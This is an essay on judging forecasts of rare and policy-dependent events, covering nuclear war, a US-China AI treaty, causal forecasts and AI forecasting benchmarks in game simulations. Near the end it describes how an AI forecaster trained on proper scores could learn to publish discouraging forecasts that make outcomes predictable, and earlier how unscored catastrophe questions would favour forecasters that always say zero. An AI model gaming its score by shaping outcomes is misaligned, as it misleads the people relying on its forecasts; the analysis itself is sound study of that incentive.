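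The specialists' better record is also little help in judging the future risk, because the two groups gave almost the same forecasts for 2047 and 2097. But forecasters in 1997 who thought deterrence was fragile gave much higher estimates at every horizon than those who did not. In the 2024 survey, Williams and colleagues found no significant link of this kind.

The record since 1945 is longer but also leaves the yearly chance of nuclear use uncertain. If that chance had been 5%, the probability of no nuclear use in the 79 years to 2024 would have been only 2%. At 1% a year it would have been 45%, and at 0.1% it would have been 92%. The absence of nuclear use is therefore strong evidence against 5%, but it is only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%.

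### How many questions it takes to tell 1% from 0.1%

Suppose a forecaster could answer many questions about events that each have a true chance of 1%. One forecaster says 1% every time and a rival says 0.1%. When an event doesn't happen, the rival's Brier score is better by 0.01² − 0.001² = 0.000099. When it does happen, the rival's score is worse by 0.999² − 0.99² = 0.017901. On average, the rival loses

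0.01 × 0.017901 − 0.99 × 0.000099 = 0.000081

points per question, which is the square of the 0.009 gap between the forecasts.

Luck easily hides a difference this small. The score gap on each question takes one of two values 0.018 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.018 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.001791, about 22 times the average gap. Over *N* independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.001791/√N. The expected gap reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for calling a difference real, when

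N = (2 × 0.001791 / 0.000081)² ≈ 1,956,

or about 2,000 questions.

The log score does better because it depends on the ratio between the forecasts. When the event happens, the rival loses ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.303. When it doesn't, the rival gains ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.00905. The average loss is 0.01407 and the standard deviation is 0.2300, so

N = (2 × 0.2300 / 0.01407)² ≈ 1,070.

Even with that many questions, the observed gap would be less than two standard errors about half the time. The next table shows how often the rival, who is wrong by a factor of ten, would have the better average score.

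| Number of questions | Worse forecaster ahead on Brier score | Worse forecaster ahead on log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 20 | 82% | 82% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 500 | 12% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 1% | Under 0.1% |

For the Brier score, the same calculation works for any true chance *q* and mistaken forecast *p*:

N = 16q(1 − q) / (p − q)².

It takes about 60 forecasting questions to distinguish a probability of 25% from one of 2.5%, but about 20,000 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%. An ordinary tournament can therefore reveal tenfold errors in forecasts of more likely events, but not of very unlikely ones.

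Earthquake researchers face a similar problem. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) tests scoring rules on events with a true chance of 1 in 1,000, using between 2,000 and 20,000 cases. It recommends checking, before any results come in, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish between the forecasts. The expected data could not distinguish between forecasts of nuclear catastrophe. Asking each year whether one will happen anywhere in the world yields one result a year, so 2,000 results would take 2,000 years. At a true chance of 1% a year, about 20 of those years would bring a catastrophe.

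Asking separately about each pair of nuclear-armed countries would produce more questions per year, but the true probability for most pairs would be much smaller, and the outcomes would be correlated because one crisis could draw in several countries. Under the effective-sample formula used above for AI forecasts, a correlation of just 0.001 would make 2,000 questions equivalent to about 670 independent ones.

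An AI forecaster could answer thousands of questions about rare but routine events, such as company bankruptcies. A good score would show that it handles small probabilities well when it has many past cases to learn from. Further argument would be needed to show that this skill transfers to nuclear war, where it would have no past cases to learn from.

Some evidence suggests that skilled people can distinguish between probabilities close to zero. In an article from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Jeffrey Friedman, who led the analysis of the intelligence tournament data, said that precise numbers generally helped forecasters most when they were describing very small probabilities. He said the difference between 5% and 2%, for example, could matter for policy. But the tournament's organisers had chosen events they thought had a 10–90% chance, so many of the very low forecasts were probably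 made near a deadline, when little time was left for the event to happen. Judging that a government will survive the last week before a deadline is much easier than judging whether nuclear peace will last until 2045.

The Brier score can also favour the wrong kind of error. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of zero scores better on average than one of 2.5%, because zero is closer. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes that the score encourages forecasts that are too low and should not be used to evaluate forecasting systems. This goes too far, since the score is still proper, meaning that forecasters can expect to score best by reporting the probability they believe. But a leader who uses it to choose between two mistaken advisers may well pick the one who sees no danger.

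*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), which introduced a test for AI forecasters, similarly criticizes current scores. It also warns that people who are told the probability is low may act as if there were no risk, and so increase the danger.

### How yearly risks add up

If the chance of nuclear war is *f* in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in *T* years is

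P = 1 − (1 − f)^T.

Tetlock and colleagues use a 1% annual risk of nuclear war as an example, without endorsing it. At that rate, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, so the chance of war is 63.4%. Adding the yearly risks would overstate it as 100%.

| Yearly chance | Over 20 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
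| 2% | 33.2% | 86.7% |

If an adviser puts the annual probability of nuclear war at 0.1% when it is really 1%, the estimate is off by less than one percentage point for the next year but by 54 points over a century. No realistic record of yearly forecasts would reveal the error.

People also find the arithmetic hard. In the proliferation and border exercises, forecasters' 10- and 25-year estimates differed by an average of eight percentage points from those the formula gives when applied to their 5-year estimates. Forecasters whose 5-year estimates were 10% or more usually raised them too little for the longer periods. Some may have done so deliberately, because they expected the risk to fall.

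The formula assumes that the yearly chance of nuclear war stays constant. At 1% a year, the risk over a century is 63.4%. If the chance starts at 1% but halves every 20 years, the risk is about 32%, and if it doubles every 20 years, war is almost certain. Whether the chance rises or falls depends on arms races, treaties, new weapons and how leaders behave in a crisis, so assuming a constant rate is itself a forecast about strategy. A leader who accepts the 63.4% figure is assuming that no government, including their own, will make the world much safer or more dangerous for a hundred years.

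The 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues also asked how much six policies would reduce the risk. The policies included a secure communications network for leaders of all nuclear-armed states and reviews of each country's safeguards against accidental use. The median expert thought that all six together would halve the risk by 2045, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%. These are causal forecasts, so they are even harder to check than the original estimates.

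Uncertainty about the yearly chance of nuclear war also affects the estimated risk over a century. Suppose a leader thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The risk over a century is then the average of 9.5% and 85.3%, or about 47%. Using the average yearly chance of 1% would give about 63%, which is too high because each peaceful year makes the lower rate more likely.

### Taleb's objection and Tetlock's reply

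Even a perfectly calibrated probability of nuclear war would not show how bad the war would be. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), the former options trader Nassim Taleb and Tetlock distinguished yes-or-no predictions from real exposures, where the size of the gain or loss varies. They later disagreed about what this distinction means for forecasting tournaments.

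Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, gives the example of a trader who expects the market to rise but bets that it will fall. The bet is consistent with the forecast because a fall, though less likely, could be enormous. A trader can therefore make money despite a poor record on yes-or-no predictions, or go bankrupt despite an excellent one.

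The mathematical version concerns losses above some threshold *K*, such as 10 million deaths. The expected loss from such events is

probability of exceeding K × average loss when it is exceeded.

A common shortcut replaces the average loss above a threshold *K* with *K*. This works well for quantities like human height, where values just above a high threshold are far more common than values well above it. It fails for fat-tailed quantities, where the chance of exceeding *K* falls only in proportion to K^(−α). The correct average is then α/(α − 1) times *K*, provided α is above 1. For α = 1.16, which matches the rule of thumb that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, the shortcut is too low by a factor of about seven.

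*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) puts α for wars well below 1, where the formula gives no finite average. In practice the world's population limits the deaths, but the average remains huge. If, for illustration, α is 0.5 and deaths are capped at 8 billion, the average war that kills more than 10 million people kills about 283 million. At a 1% chance of such a war, the expected toll is 2.8 million deaths, while the shortcut gives 100,000.

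Probability and expected loss can move in opposite directions. Nuclear deterrence might have this effect if it prevents most wars between great powers but makes the remaining ones far deadlier. A forecaster could then be right that war had become less likely, even though the expected number of deaths had risen. Taleb and colleagues conclude that skill at predicting the probability provides no information about the expected loss, and they ask whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision.

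Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, had already answered an earlier version of this criticism. They said the superforecasting programme was meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, not to measure extreme risks. They also conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly.

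Their main counterargument is that precaution also requires estimating probabilities. A government cannot prepare fully for every disaster someone can imagine, from genetically modified crops to particle colliders. It has to decide which are too improbable to act on, and it will do so badly if it pretends not to be estimating probabilities. They ask what a prudent president would have done in autumn 2019 if early warnings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%, and whether the briefers' track records would have made the president more likely to act.

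Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with approximate figures from tournament forecasting. To catch 84% of real threats, a government relying on superforecasters would have to accept false alarms in 50% of the other cases. With ordinary forecasters, the false alarm rate would be 67%. If only 1% of suspected threats were real, even superforecasters would raise about 59 false alarms for each threat they caught. The accuracy figures come from events with much higher base rates, so the real ratio could be worse. The example gives some support to both sides, since better forecasts reduce false alarms but still leave a government with a great many.

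Taleb is right that a good Brier score is no evidence of skill at judging how deadly a war would be. But saying that the probability provides no information goes too far, because expected loss is the probability times the average severity. A policy that makes war half as likely without changing its severity halves the expected loss. A leader needs estimates of both the probability and the severity, and tournaments test only estimates of the probability.

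One remedy is to ask about several thresholds, such as 10 million, 100 million and a billion deaths, or to ask for a full range of outcomes. Tetlock and colleagues agree that extreme risks call for this, along with log scoring. But wars that pass each higher threshold are rarer, so forecasts about them are harder to score. Williams and colleagues asked about only one threshold, and they warn against using their results to judge whether a policy is worth its cost, because much of the benefit may come from preventing wars that kill far more than 10 million people.

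### Scoring the steps towards a war

Forecasters can still be scored on events that might lead to a nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues suggest small naval clashes in the South China Sea, which are common enough to forecast and may be early warnings of something worse. The 2024 survey similarly asked participants about many events that could happen by 2030, and how each would change their estimate of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045.

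| Event by 2030 | Chance (experts) | Effect on estimate (experts) | Chance (superforecasters) | Effect on estimate (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | × 2.3 | 19% | × 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | × 1.5 | 30% | × 1.2 |
| Fighting between Russia and the US kills more than 500 in a year | 5% | × 3.1 | 1.8% | × 2.8 |
| A country deliberately detonates a nuclear weapon, other than in a test | 1% | × 4 | 0.5% | × 6.7 |

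A forecasting record is informative for questions like those in the first two rows. If experts and superforecasters differ on enough events with chances near 25%, a few dozen results could show which group judges them better. The original problem still applies to the last row, because forecasts of that event are almost as hard to score as forecasts of the catastrophe.

The multipliers are even harder to test. By 2030 everyone will know whether China has invaded Taiwan, so forecasts of an invasion can be scored. Estimates of what would follow an invasion can be scored only if one happens, and then against a single case. The median expert's figures imply about an 11.5% chance that an invasion would be followed by a catastrophe by 2045. Two advisers who put this chance at 1% and 40% could have identical records on every earlier step, but a leader deciding how to respond to an invasion would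 most need to know which of them to believe.

Near-misses are also weak evidence of how likely nuclear war is. Researchers can establish what happened during the Cuban missile crisis, but they can only estimate the chance that it would have ended in nuclear war, because that depends on events that did not occur. In the 1997 exercise, forecasters who thought the Cold War had included fewer close calls scored better on nuclear war. That doesn't show they were right about the Cold War, since they also gave nuclear war lower probabilities, which score better when no war occurs.

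It is also unclear whether a near-miss should raise or lower a forecast. The median participant in 2024 would not have changed their estimate after an accidental nuclear detonation, and about 15% would have lowered it because they thought the shock might persuade governments to reduce the danger. Counting accidents and skirmishes helps identify weak safeguards, but turning the count into a probability of war requires knowing how often such events escalate, which forecasters could learn directly only from actual nuclear wars.

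### When nobody is left to keep score

As with extinction, a war that ended civilisation might leave nobody able or willing to score the forecasts. In that case, nobody would apply the log score's unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that happens, which is supposed to deter complacency. A developer who selected AI forecasters by their results on these questions would therefore end up with those that always assign zero probability.

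## A US-China treaty to slow AI

Leaders also ask about unlikely events they want to bring about, and the probability of such events depends partly on what those leaders do. In July 2026 Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres' activity. FutureSearch's system gave it 1% and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that had recently put its money and energy into getting such a treaty. The forecasts worried him, but he did not accept them.

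### Whether to accept a 1% forecast

Specialised AI forecasters like these two had nearly matched the best humans on ordinary questions, and these two gave similar answers. Alexander, by contrast, badly wanted a treaty, which is a good reason to distrust his estimate.

Human analysts were not optimistic either. Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) predicted little agreement. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) judged a sweeping deal to slow AI unlikely but cooperation on the worst risks possible. The full headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advises readers not to count the two leaders out. These assessments don't support 1% in particular, because "unlikely" could as easily mean 15%.

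One of Alexander's two reasons for not deferring was that AI forecasters had not proved themselves on this kind of question. He was right. Their records consist mostly of questions that resolve within months, and no country has ever signed a treaty like this one.

His other reason was that AI experts, including people in his movement, had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters had. This is weaker evidence about a treaty, because most of those successes concerned technology, while a treaty depends on two governments. Nardo argues that people who forecast AI capabilities well have a worse record on geopolitics. Still, if AI advances faster than forecasters expect, or causes a serious accident, both governments will probably feel more pressure to agree. Forecasters who underestimate AI progress may therefore also underestimate the chance of a treaty, but nobody knows by how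 much.

Alexander also raised the objection that he had complained about other people being too stubborn to trust AI forecasters, then rejected the forecasters himself the first time they challenged his worldview. If he would not have dismissed a forecast of 40% on the same grounds, his real objection was to the answer. A leader can guard against this by deciding which kinds of question to trust a forecaster on before seeing any forecasts.

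Calling a forecast unreliable also doesn't make it too low. If the two systems knew nothing useful about treaties, Alexander would be left with whatever he believed before, and he would need a reason for that as well. A compromise is to give the forecast some weight. Suppose someone starts at 15% and sees an AI forecast of 1.5%. Weighting the two equally on the odds scale gives odds of

√(0.15/0.85 × 0.015/0.985) = 0.052,

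or a probability of about 5%. Equal weights are a judgment call, but some such compromise seems more sensible than swallowing the 1.5% whole or ignoring it.

The wording of the question also matters. Alexander mentions no deadline, and 1% by the end of 2027 would be a very different forecast from 1% by 2045. The question also covered only a treaty that slows AI and comes with cryptographic verification. On 26 September, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Further talks were due in November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The agreement falls far short of a treaty, so the forecasts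 may well be right. But a leader who took 1% to mean that no cooperation on AI was possible would have been wrong within three months.

### What 1% means to someone who can act

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the US government makes a major diplomatic push for a treaty. With a push, a treaty has an 8% chance, and without one it has a 0.2% chance. These figures are invented. The overall chance is

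0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 0.2% = 0.98%,

almost exactly FutureSearch's forecast. Yet a treaty is forty times as likely with a push as without one.

The 0.98% chance of success is partly a forecast of the president's own behaviour. It is so low mainly because the forecaster thinks the president probably won't push for a treaty. For a president who has already decided to push for one, the relevant figure is 8%.

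Many other sets of beliefs would produce the same overall figure.

| Chance of a push | Chance of a treaty with a push | Chance without one | Overall chance | How many times as likely with a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.2% | 0.98% | 40 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.98% | 0.98% | 1.02 |
| 60% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.98% | 7.5 |
| 1% | 40% | 0.59% | 0.98% | 68 |

A push for a treaty is a waste of effort if it raises the chance of one from 0.98% to 1%, but a government that wants a treaty would be foolish not to try if a push raises the chance from 0.59% to 40%. The overall forecast is the same in both cases, so it can't help the president decide whether to push.

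With an 8% chance of success, a push for a treaty would still fail 92 times in 100. Whether the attempt is worthwhile depends on the value of a treaty and the downsides of trying, which might include concessions to China or a public humiliation. To weigh these, the president needs a forecaster to estimate how much a push would raise the chance of a treaty, which here is 7.8 percentage points.

### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

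Even the comparison between 8% and 0.2% may not show what a major push would achieve, because governments tend to make one when a treaty already looks possible, perhaps after an AI accident has frightened both countries. The next table describes 10,000 imaginary futures that match the invented figures.

| Conditions | Does the government push? | Futures | Futures with a treaty | Chance of a treaty |
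|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Yes | 816 | 80 | 9.8% |
| Favourable | No | 184 | 18 | 9.8% |
| Unfavourable | Yes | 184 | 0 | 0% |
| Unfavourable | No | 8,816 | 0 | 0% |

Of the 1,000 futures with a push, 80 (8%) end in a treaty, compared with 18 (0.2%) of the 9,000 without one. Treaties are therefore forty times as common in futures with a push, even though the push has no effect. The chance of a treaty is 9.8% in favourable conditions and zero in unfavourable ones, with or without a push.

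These futures give different answers to three questions that are easy to confuse:

- The plain question is how likely a treaty is. The answer is 0.98%.
- The conditional question is how likely a treaty is if a push comes about. The answer is 8%.
- The causal question is how much a push would change the chance of a treaty, or P(treaty | do(push)) − P(treaty | do(no push)). Here do(push) means that someone makes the push happen whatever the conditions are. The answer is 0.

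A real push would probably have some effect, and the example shows only that the two conditional forecasts can't be used to measure it. They can also understate the effect. If governments push hardest when relations are at their worst, pushes that work can look useless. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells users that when the two conditional forecasts hardly differ, the condition has no bearing on the outcome. This is true for prediction, but the condition may still affect the outcome.

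A conditional forecast can give very different probabilities with and without a policy for reasons unrelated to the policy's effects. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example close to a leader's decision about halting AI training. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, forecast about a 62% chance of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage if US legislation paused frontier training before the end of 2026, and an 8% chance if it did not. Most readers would conclude that a pause makes a disaster about eight times as likely.

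The model gave the legislation only a 1.5% chance of passing. Its explanation was that Congress would act so quickly only after a severe shock, which would cause both the pause and the damage. The explanation did not suggest that the pause itself would cause the damage. The author considers this a well-reasoned answer to the wrong question, which seems right. A head of government who saw only the two percentages might conclude that a pause would be harmful and reject it, though the forecast gave no reason to think so.

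Forecasting organisations have sometimes overstated what conditional forecasts can do. In FAS's *Prepping for the CLIMATE TIPPING POINTS TOURNAMENT with Metaculus’ Gaia Dempsey*, Dempsey said that they would make the relative value of climate policies "unmistakably clear". Conditional forecasts help to find early indicators, for which a correlation is enough, but choosing a policy requires knowing its effects.

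### Markets that refund bets on untaken options

Some people hope to answer the causal question with decision markets, in which traders bet on what will happen under each option a leader is considering. One market would cover whether the two countries sign a treaty if the president pushes for one, and another whether they sign if the president doesn't. Once the president has chosen, the organisers settle the bets on that option and refund the rest, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other option. The president is meant to treat the difference between the two prices as the effect of pushing.

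The refunds prevent this. Traders in the push market gain or lose money only in futures where the president pushes, so they consider whatever made the president push. In the 10,000 futures above, well-informed traders would pay up to 8 cents with a push, and 0.2 cents without one, for a bet that returns $1 if there is a treaty, even though the push has no effect. More traders or better AI forecasters would not help, because these prices are the correct answers to the conditional questions.

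A president who promises to follow the prices can also give some traders a reason to manipulate them. Suppose a trader knows that the no-push market is badly mispriced. The trader can profit from this only if the president doesn't push, and so benefits from driving down the price in the push market. If that works, the organisers refund the trader's bets in the push market, so the manipulation costs nothing.

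Choosing partly at random would solve both problems. The president could announce a 1 in 20 chance that a fair lottery will make the decision, and the organisers could settle bets only if it does. Whether the lottery picked a push would not depend on the conditions. In the example, conditions would be favourable for one in ten lottery pushes, so the chance of a treaty would be 0.10 × 9.8% = 0.98%. The chance would be the same if the lottery picked no push, and the equal prices would correctly show that pushing has no effect. Traders also couldn't profit by influencing the president's choice, because bets would settle only when the lottery decided.

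This might work for a foundation that makes hundreds of small grants and can award a few of them at random, but it wouldn't work for a treaty. No government would let a lottery decide whether to open negotiations with China or halt AI training, and traders wouldn't believe a promise to do so. Chinese leaders would also respond differently to a push they knew had been chosen by lottery, so the market would measure the effect of a half-hearted gesture rather than the serious offer the president wanted to know about.

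FutureSearch cites a 2022 essay by the blogger Dynomight that lists several fixes, including randomising, waiting for natural experiments, using the timing of events and controlling for common causes. FutureSearch considers each a partial fix.

### Asking an AI forecaster for the causal answer

An AI forecaster doesn't need a payout, so a leader could simply ask it the causal question. The difficulty is to know whether the answer is any good. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute were not enthusiastic about relying on a prompt, but they told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones. The forecaster lists the conditions that might affect both the push and the treaty, forecasts the treaty under every combination of them, and averages:

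P(treaty | do(push)) = Σ P(c) × P(treaty | push, c),

where *c* stands for one combination. It then does the same for no push. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Nobody would ask human forecasters to work through them, but an AI system can do so for a little more money.

In the 10,000 futures above, this method would give the right answer because the forecaster knows the only relevant condition. In real diplomacy, the list of conditions might omit something important, such as a private conversation between the two leaders. The list could also include too much. If it contains "the two presidents hold a summit on AI", and a push works mainly by bringing about a summit, then comparing futures with the same summit outcome hides most of the push's effect. Most of the 1,024 combinations will also have no precedent, so each forecast is as hard to check as the original one. According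 to Alexander, at least one company already tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works.

A developer of FutureSearch's forecaster took a related approach in *world modeling the us vs anthropic standoff on claude fable*, linking many AI forecasts in a causal graph. Prediction markets covered the main outcomes of that dispute, so the developer could compare the AI forecasts of those outcomes with a human crowd's. But we can't use markets on outcomes to check the causal links in the graph.

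FutureSearch's commercial product is simpler. It added explicitly causal forecasts after Alexander sent it a draft of his July article. The company tells its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with the person deciding, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical that includes other people's reactions. It says the method needs four things:

1. Someone specific is making the decision.
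2. That person supplies the context.
3. The decision is soon.
4. The decision is hard to undo.

A grantmaker wiring money to a charity meets all four conditions. A president considering a push for a treaty might meet the first three, but could abandon the talks the following month, so the forecaster would have to predict a long series of further choices. The halt to AI training has the same problem if the government can lift it early. FutureSearch admits that it did not fix its own example about pause legislation.

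Judging by the reasoning it has observed, the company says the product appears to work as well as a great human forecaster. It also stresses that the underlying forecaster has a validated track record. But that record comes from ordinary questions, so a customer still has to assume the skill transfers to causal ones.

### Tests in simulated worlds

The little evidence available gives reason to doubt that assumption. Alexander attributes the AI systems' weaker results on conditional questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's test of about 2025 to what seemed like a "weird misunderstanding", as if the models did not fully understand what such questions meant. The experts he interviewed in November 2026 expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They would not guess whether AI systems were now better or worse at such questions than an average smart person, but thought the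 systems were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

For causal questions, the institute uses simulations. In 2017, IARPA's FOCUS programme similarly proposed testing counterfactual forecasts on computer-played games of *Civilization*, in which rival peoples build cities, develop technologies and go to war. The institute's researchers use Freeciv, a free clone of the game. They can save a game, change one thing, play on from the same position and see what difference it makes.

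*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes two pilots. Each game stopped at turn 60, and language models received a written report on every civilisation's cities, treasury, technology and territory. The researchers then either switched one civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. The models made forecasts with and without being told about the change, and the researchers compared both sets of forecasts with what happened in the changed game.

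All nine models were closer to the truth, on average, when they knew about the change. The improvement ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. In a further check on Claude Opus 4.5, adding a meaningless condition left the Brier score almost unchanged (0.165 against 0.169), while the republic condition raised it to 0.360. So the model was reacting to the content of the change and not just to the word "if". But its forecasts under the republic condition were worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25. The pilots were demonstrations, too small to show how good AI systems are at causal forecasting.

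A larger study, also titled *ForecastBench-Sim*, followed in November (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed each saved position 1,000 times with different random events. The share of replays in which an outcome occurred gave its true probability, *q*, to within a small sampling error. They could then score a forecast *f* as (f − q)², which can't be done for real events and which removes the part of the Brier score that comes from chance.

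The study tested conditional questions in Freeciv. The researchers asked 24 models for a forecast, revealed a fact about what happened later in the game, and asked again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, so on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. Their mean error was 0.119, equivalent to being off by about 34 percentage points. A base rate from other games, which ignored the revealed fact, had an error of 0.064.

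Even without conditions, no model beat the base rate on Freeciv questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. On the conditional questions, someone who knew the true unconditional probability and ignored the revealed fact would have scored 0.015, far better than any base rate. The results are therefore clearer evidence of poor forecasting in an unfamiliar world than of a special weakness with conditional questions.

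Lee and colleagues tested causal questions in a disease simulation instead. Each outbreak spread through 5,000 simulated people, and the models forecast new infections after a vaccination campaign reached 25%, 50% or 90% of them. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. But on the same outbreaks without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat the standard equations taught in epidemiology courses, using the information in the report. Vaccination is also an easy case in one respect, because everyone knows roughly how a vaccine works, while nobody has equations for the effects of a diplomatic push.

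The researchers used general-purpose models, at the lowest reasoning setting where possible, rather than specialised systems like FutureSearch's or Preseen's. The best AI forecasters would probably have done better.

In a city-building simulation, the study's researchers also picked 940 questions about events with a true chance of 5% or less. The true chance averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. This is evidence against the idea that language models habitually dismiss unlikely events, but it is weak, because any forecaster with imperfect information will look too high on questions picked for their low true probabilities. Still, treaty advocates can't assume that the 1% and 2.2% forecasts, if they are wrong, are too low.

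### What a game could establish about diplomacy

Researchers could use a game such as Freeciv to test whether a forecaster confuses observing an event with causing it. Suppose civilisations in the game tend to become republics when they are already rich. Researchers could ask the forecaster to predict the future wealth of civilisations that became republics on their own, and then of civilisations that the researchers forced to become republics. A forecaster that gave the same answer for both groups would be making the mistake in the treaty example.

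Neither study has made that comparison yet. The June pilots forced changes in Freeciv but did not include naturally occurring ones. The November study used naturally occurring facts in Freeciv and forced changes only in the disease simulation. Alexander argues that the game could give preliminary results for the real world, since the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting need not differ between the two. That is a reasonable hope, but someone would have to test it.

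Failure would be more informative than success. A forecaster that can't separate cause from correlation in a game with fixed rules and a full written report is unlikely to do so in diplomacy, where the rules change and the other side hides information. A forecaster that passes may have learned only the rules of Freeciv, which it has probably read about, and nothing about governments.

The civilisations in these games also follow programmed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at forecasting them may not carry over to worlds with "adaptive, human-like adversaries". Chinese leaders would respond to an American push for a treaty by asking what motivated it and whether the next president would honour the agreement. And while 500 gold is the same change in every game, a "major diplomatic push" could mean a summit, an offer to relax chip export controls or a threat of sanctions. These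 would have different effects, and nobody can replay 2026 to find out which would work best.

Freeciv has wars, conquests and changes of regime. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion study, observes that models can do well by extrapolating real patterns but still fail when they are too confident that those patterns will continue. On the longest forecasts, the models gave treasuries only a 10% chance of ending below a certain level, but about half of them did. A leader could take such errors as a warning about how AI forecasters handle upheaval, but they don't show how large the errors would be in a real negotiation.

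It is also unclear whether a leader could use ordinary forecasting scores to pick a good causal forecaster. Among the 17 models in both the vaccination test and ForecastBench, scores on the two had a correlation of 0.45. The 95% interval ran from −0.14 to 0.88, so the true relationship could be strong or absent.

### Forecasts that help to bring about their own outcome

The calculations so far assume that publishing a forecast doesn't affect what happens. Suppose instead that donors and officials will support a push for a treaty only if the published chance of one is at least 5%, and that the push would raise the chance from 0.2% to 8%. If a respected AI forecaster publishes 1%, nobody pushes, and the chance stays at 0.2%. When no treaty follows, the forecaster looks right. If it publishes 8%, the push goes ahead and the chance becomes 8%.

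Let g(f) be the true chance of a treaty after someone publishes the forecast *f*. A published forecast is accurate only if g(f) = f. In this example, both 0.2% and 8% meet that requirement, so a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated by publishing either one, even though 0.2% would prevent the push and 8% would make it happen.

A proper score is a poor guide to choosing between the two forecasts because it favours the discouraging one. If *q* is the probability of a treaty, an accurate forecast has an expected Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.002 at 0.2% and 0.074 at 8%, and lower scores are better. The proof that honest forecasts get the best expected Brier score treats *q* as fixed. When the forecast can change *q*, a forecaster can improve its expected score by making the outcome more predictable, and the outcome is very predictable if nobody tries for a treaty. A developer who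 trained an AI forecaster on such questions might unintentionally reward it for doing this.

Some forecasts have the opposite effect. A high published chance of a treaty might lead its opponents to lobby harder, or its supporters to relax. Suppose opponents mobilise whenever the forecast reaches 5%, and this cuts the chance from 8% to 0.2%. Then no published forecast is accurate, because the chance is 8% if the forecast is below 5% and 0.2% otherwise. If people respond gradually rather than at a threshold, there is always at least one accurate forecast, though it may be hard to find. Warnings about disasters often make those disasters less likely, and a forecaster whose warning leads a government to prevent one will get a worse score for it.

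Alexander's two forecasts probably did very little to discourage a treaty. He kept hoping for one, and Chinese officials are unlikely to have changed course because of a blog. The effect could be much larger if governments and donors all consulted the same few AI forecasters, because one low estimate would then reach everyone who might have contributed to a push for a treaty.

Advocates can also abuse this argument, since supporters of any hopeless cause can say that it failed only because people believed the forecasts. To make that case for the treaty, its advocates would need to show that particular people gave up because of the 1% forecast, and that those people could have made the treaty substantially more likely.

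The president can do the most to bring about a treaty, and may also be the one asking for the forecast. If an adviser reports only a 1% chance of a treaty, that figure includes a guess about whether the president will pursue one, and may discourage the president from trying. The adviser can avoid this by giving two causal forecasts, one for if the president pushes for a treaty and one for if the president doesn't, because neither depends on which option the president is expected to choose.

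## Checks that do not wait for the outcome

If a president receives forecasts of what will happen after pushing for a treaty and after holding back, only one of them can be compared with what happens. The outcome of a forecast about 2045 will come too late to help anyone decide whether to trust the forecaster. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to judge such forecasts now, mostly by comparing them with other forecasts. These checks are fairly good at exposing bad forecasts, but much worse at confirming that a forecast is good.

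### When forecasters agree

The easiest check is to ask another forecaster. When Alexander asked about halving the rate of colds by 2040, the two AI forecasters (7% and 8.8%) and the human superforecaster (5–10%) largely agreed. According to Astral Codex Ten, the first answer, from FutureSearch's system, took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. Its reasons were sensible: more than 200 viruses cause colds, 50 years of vaccine research have failed, few people will use a nasal spray regularly to avoid a mild illness, and the US doesn't track colds well enough to confirm that the rate has halved.

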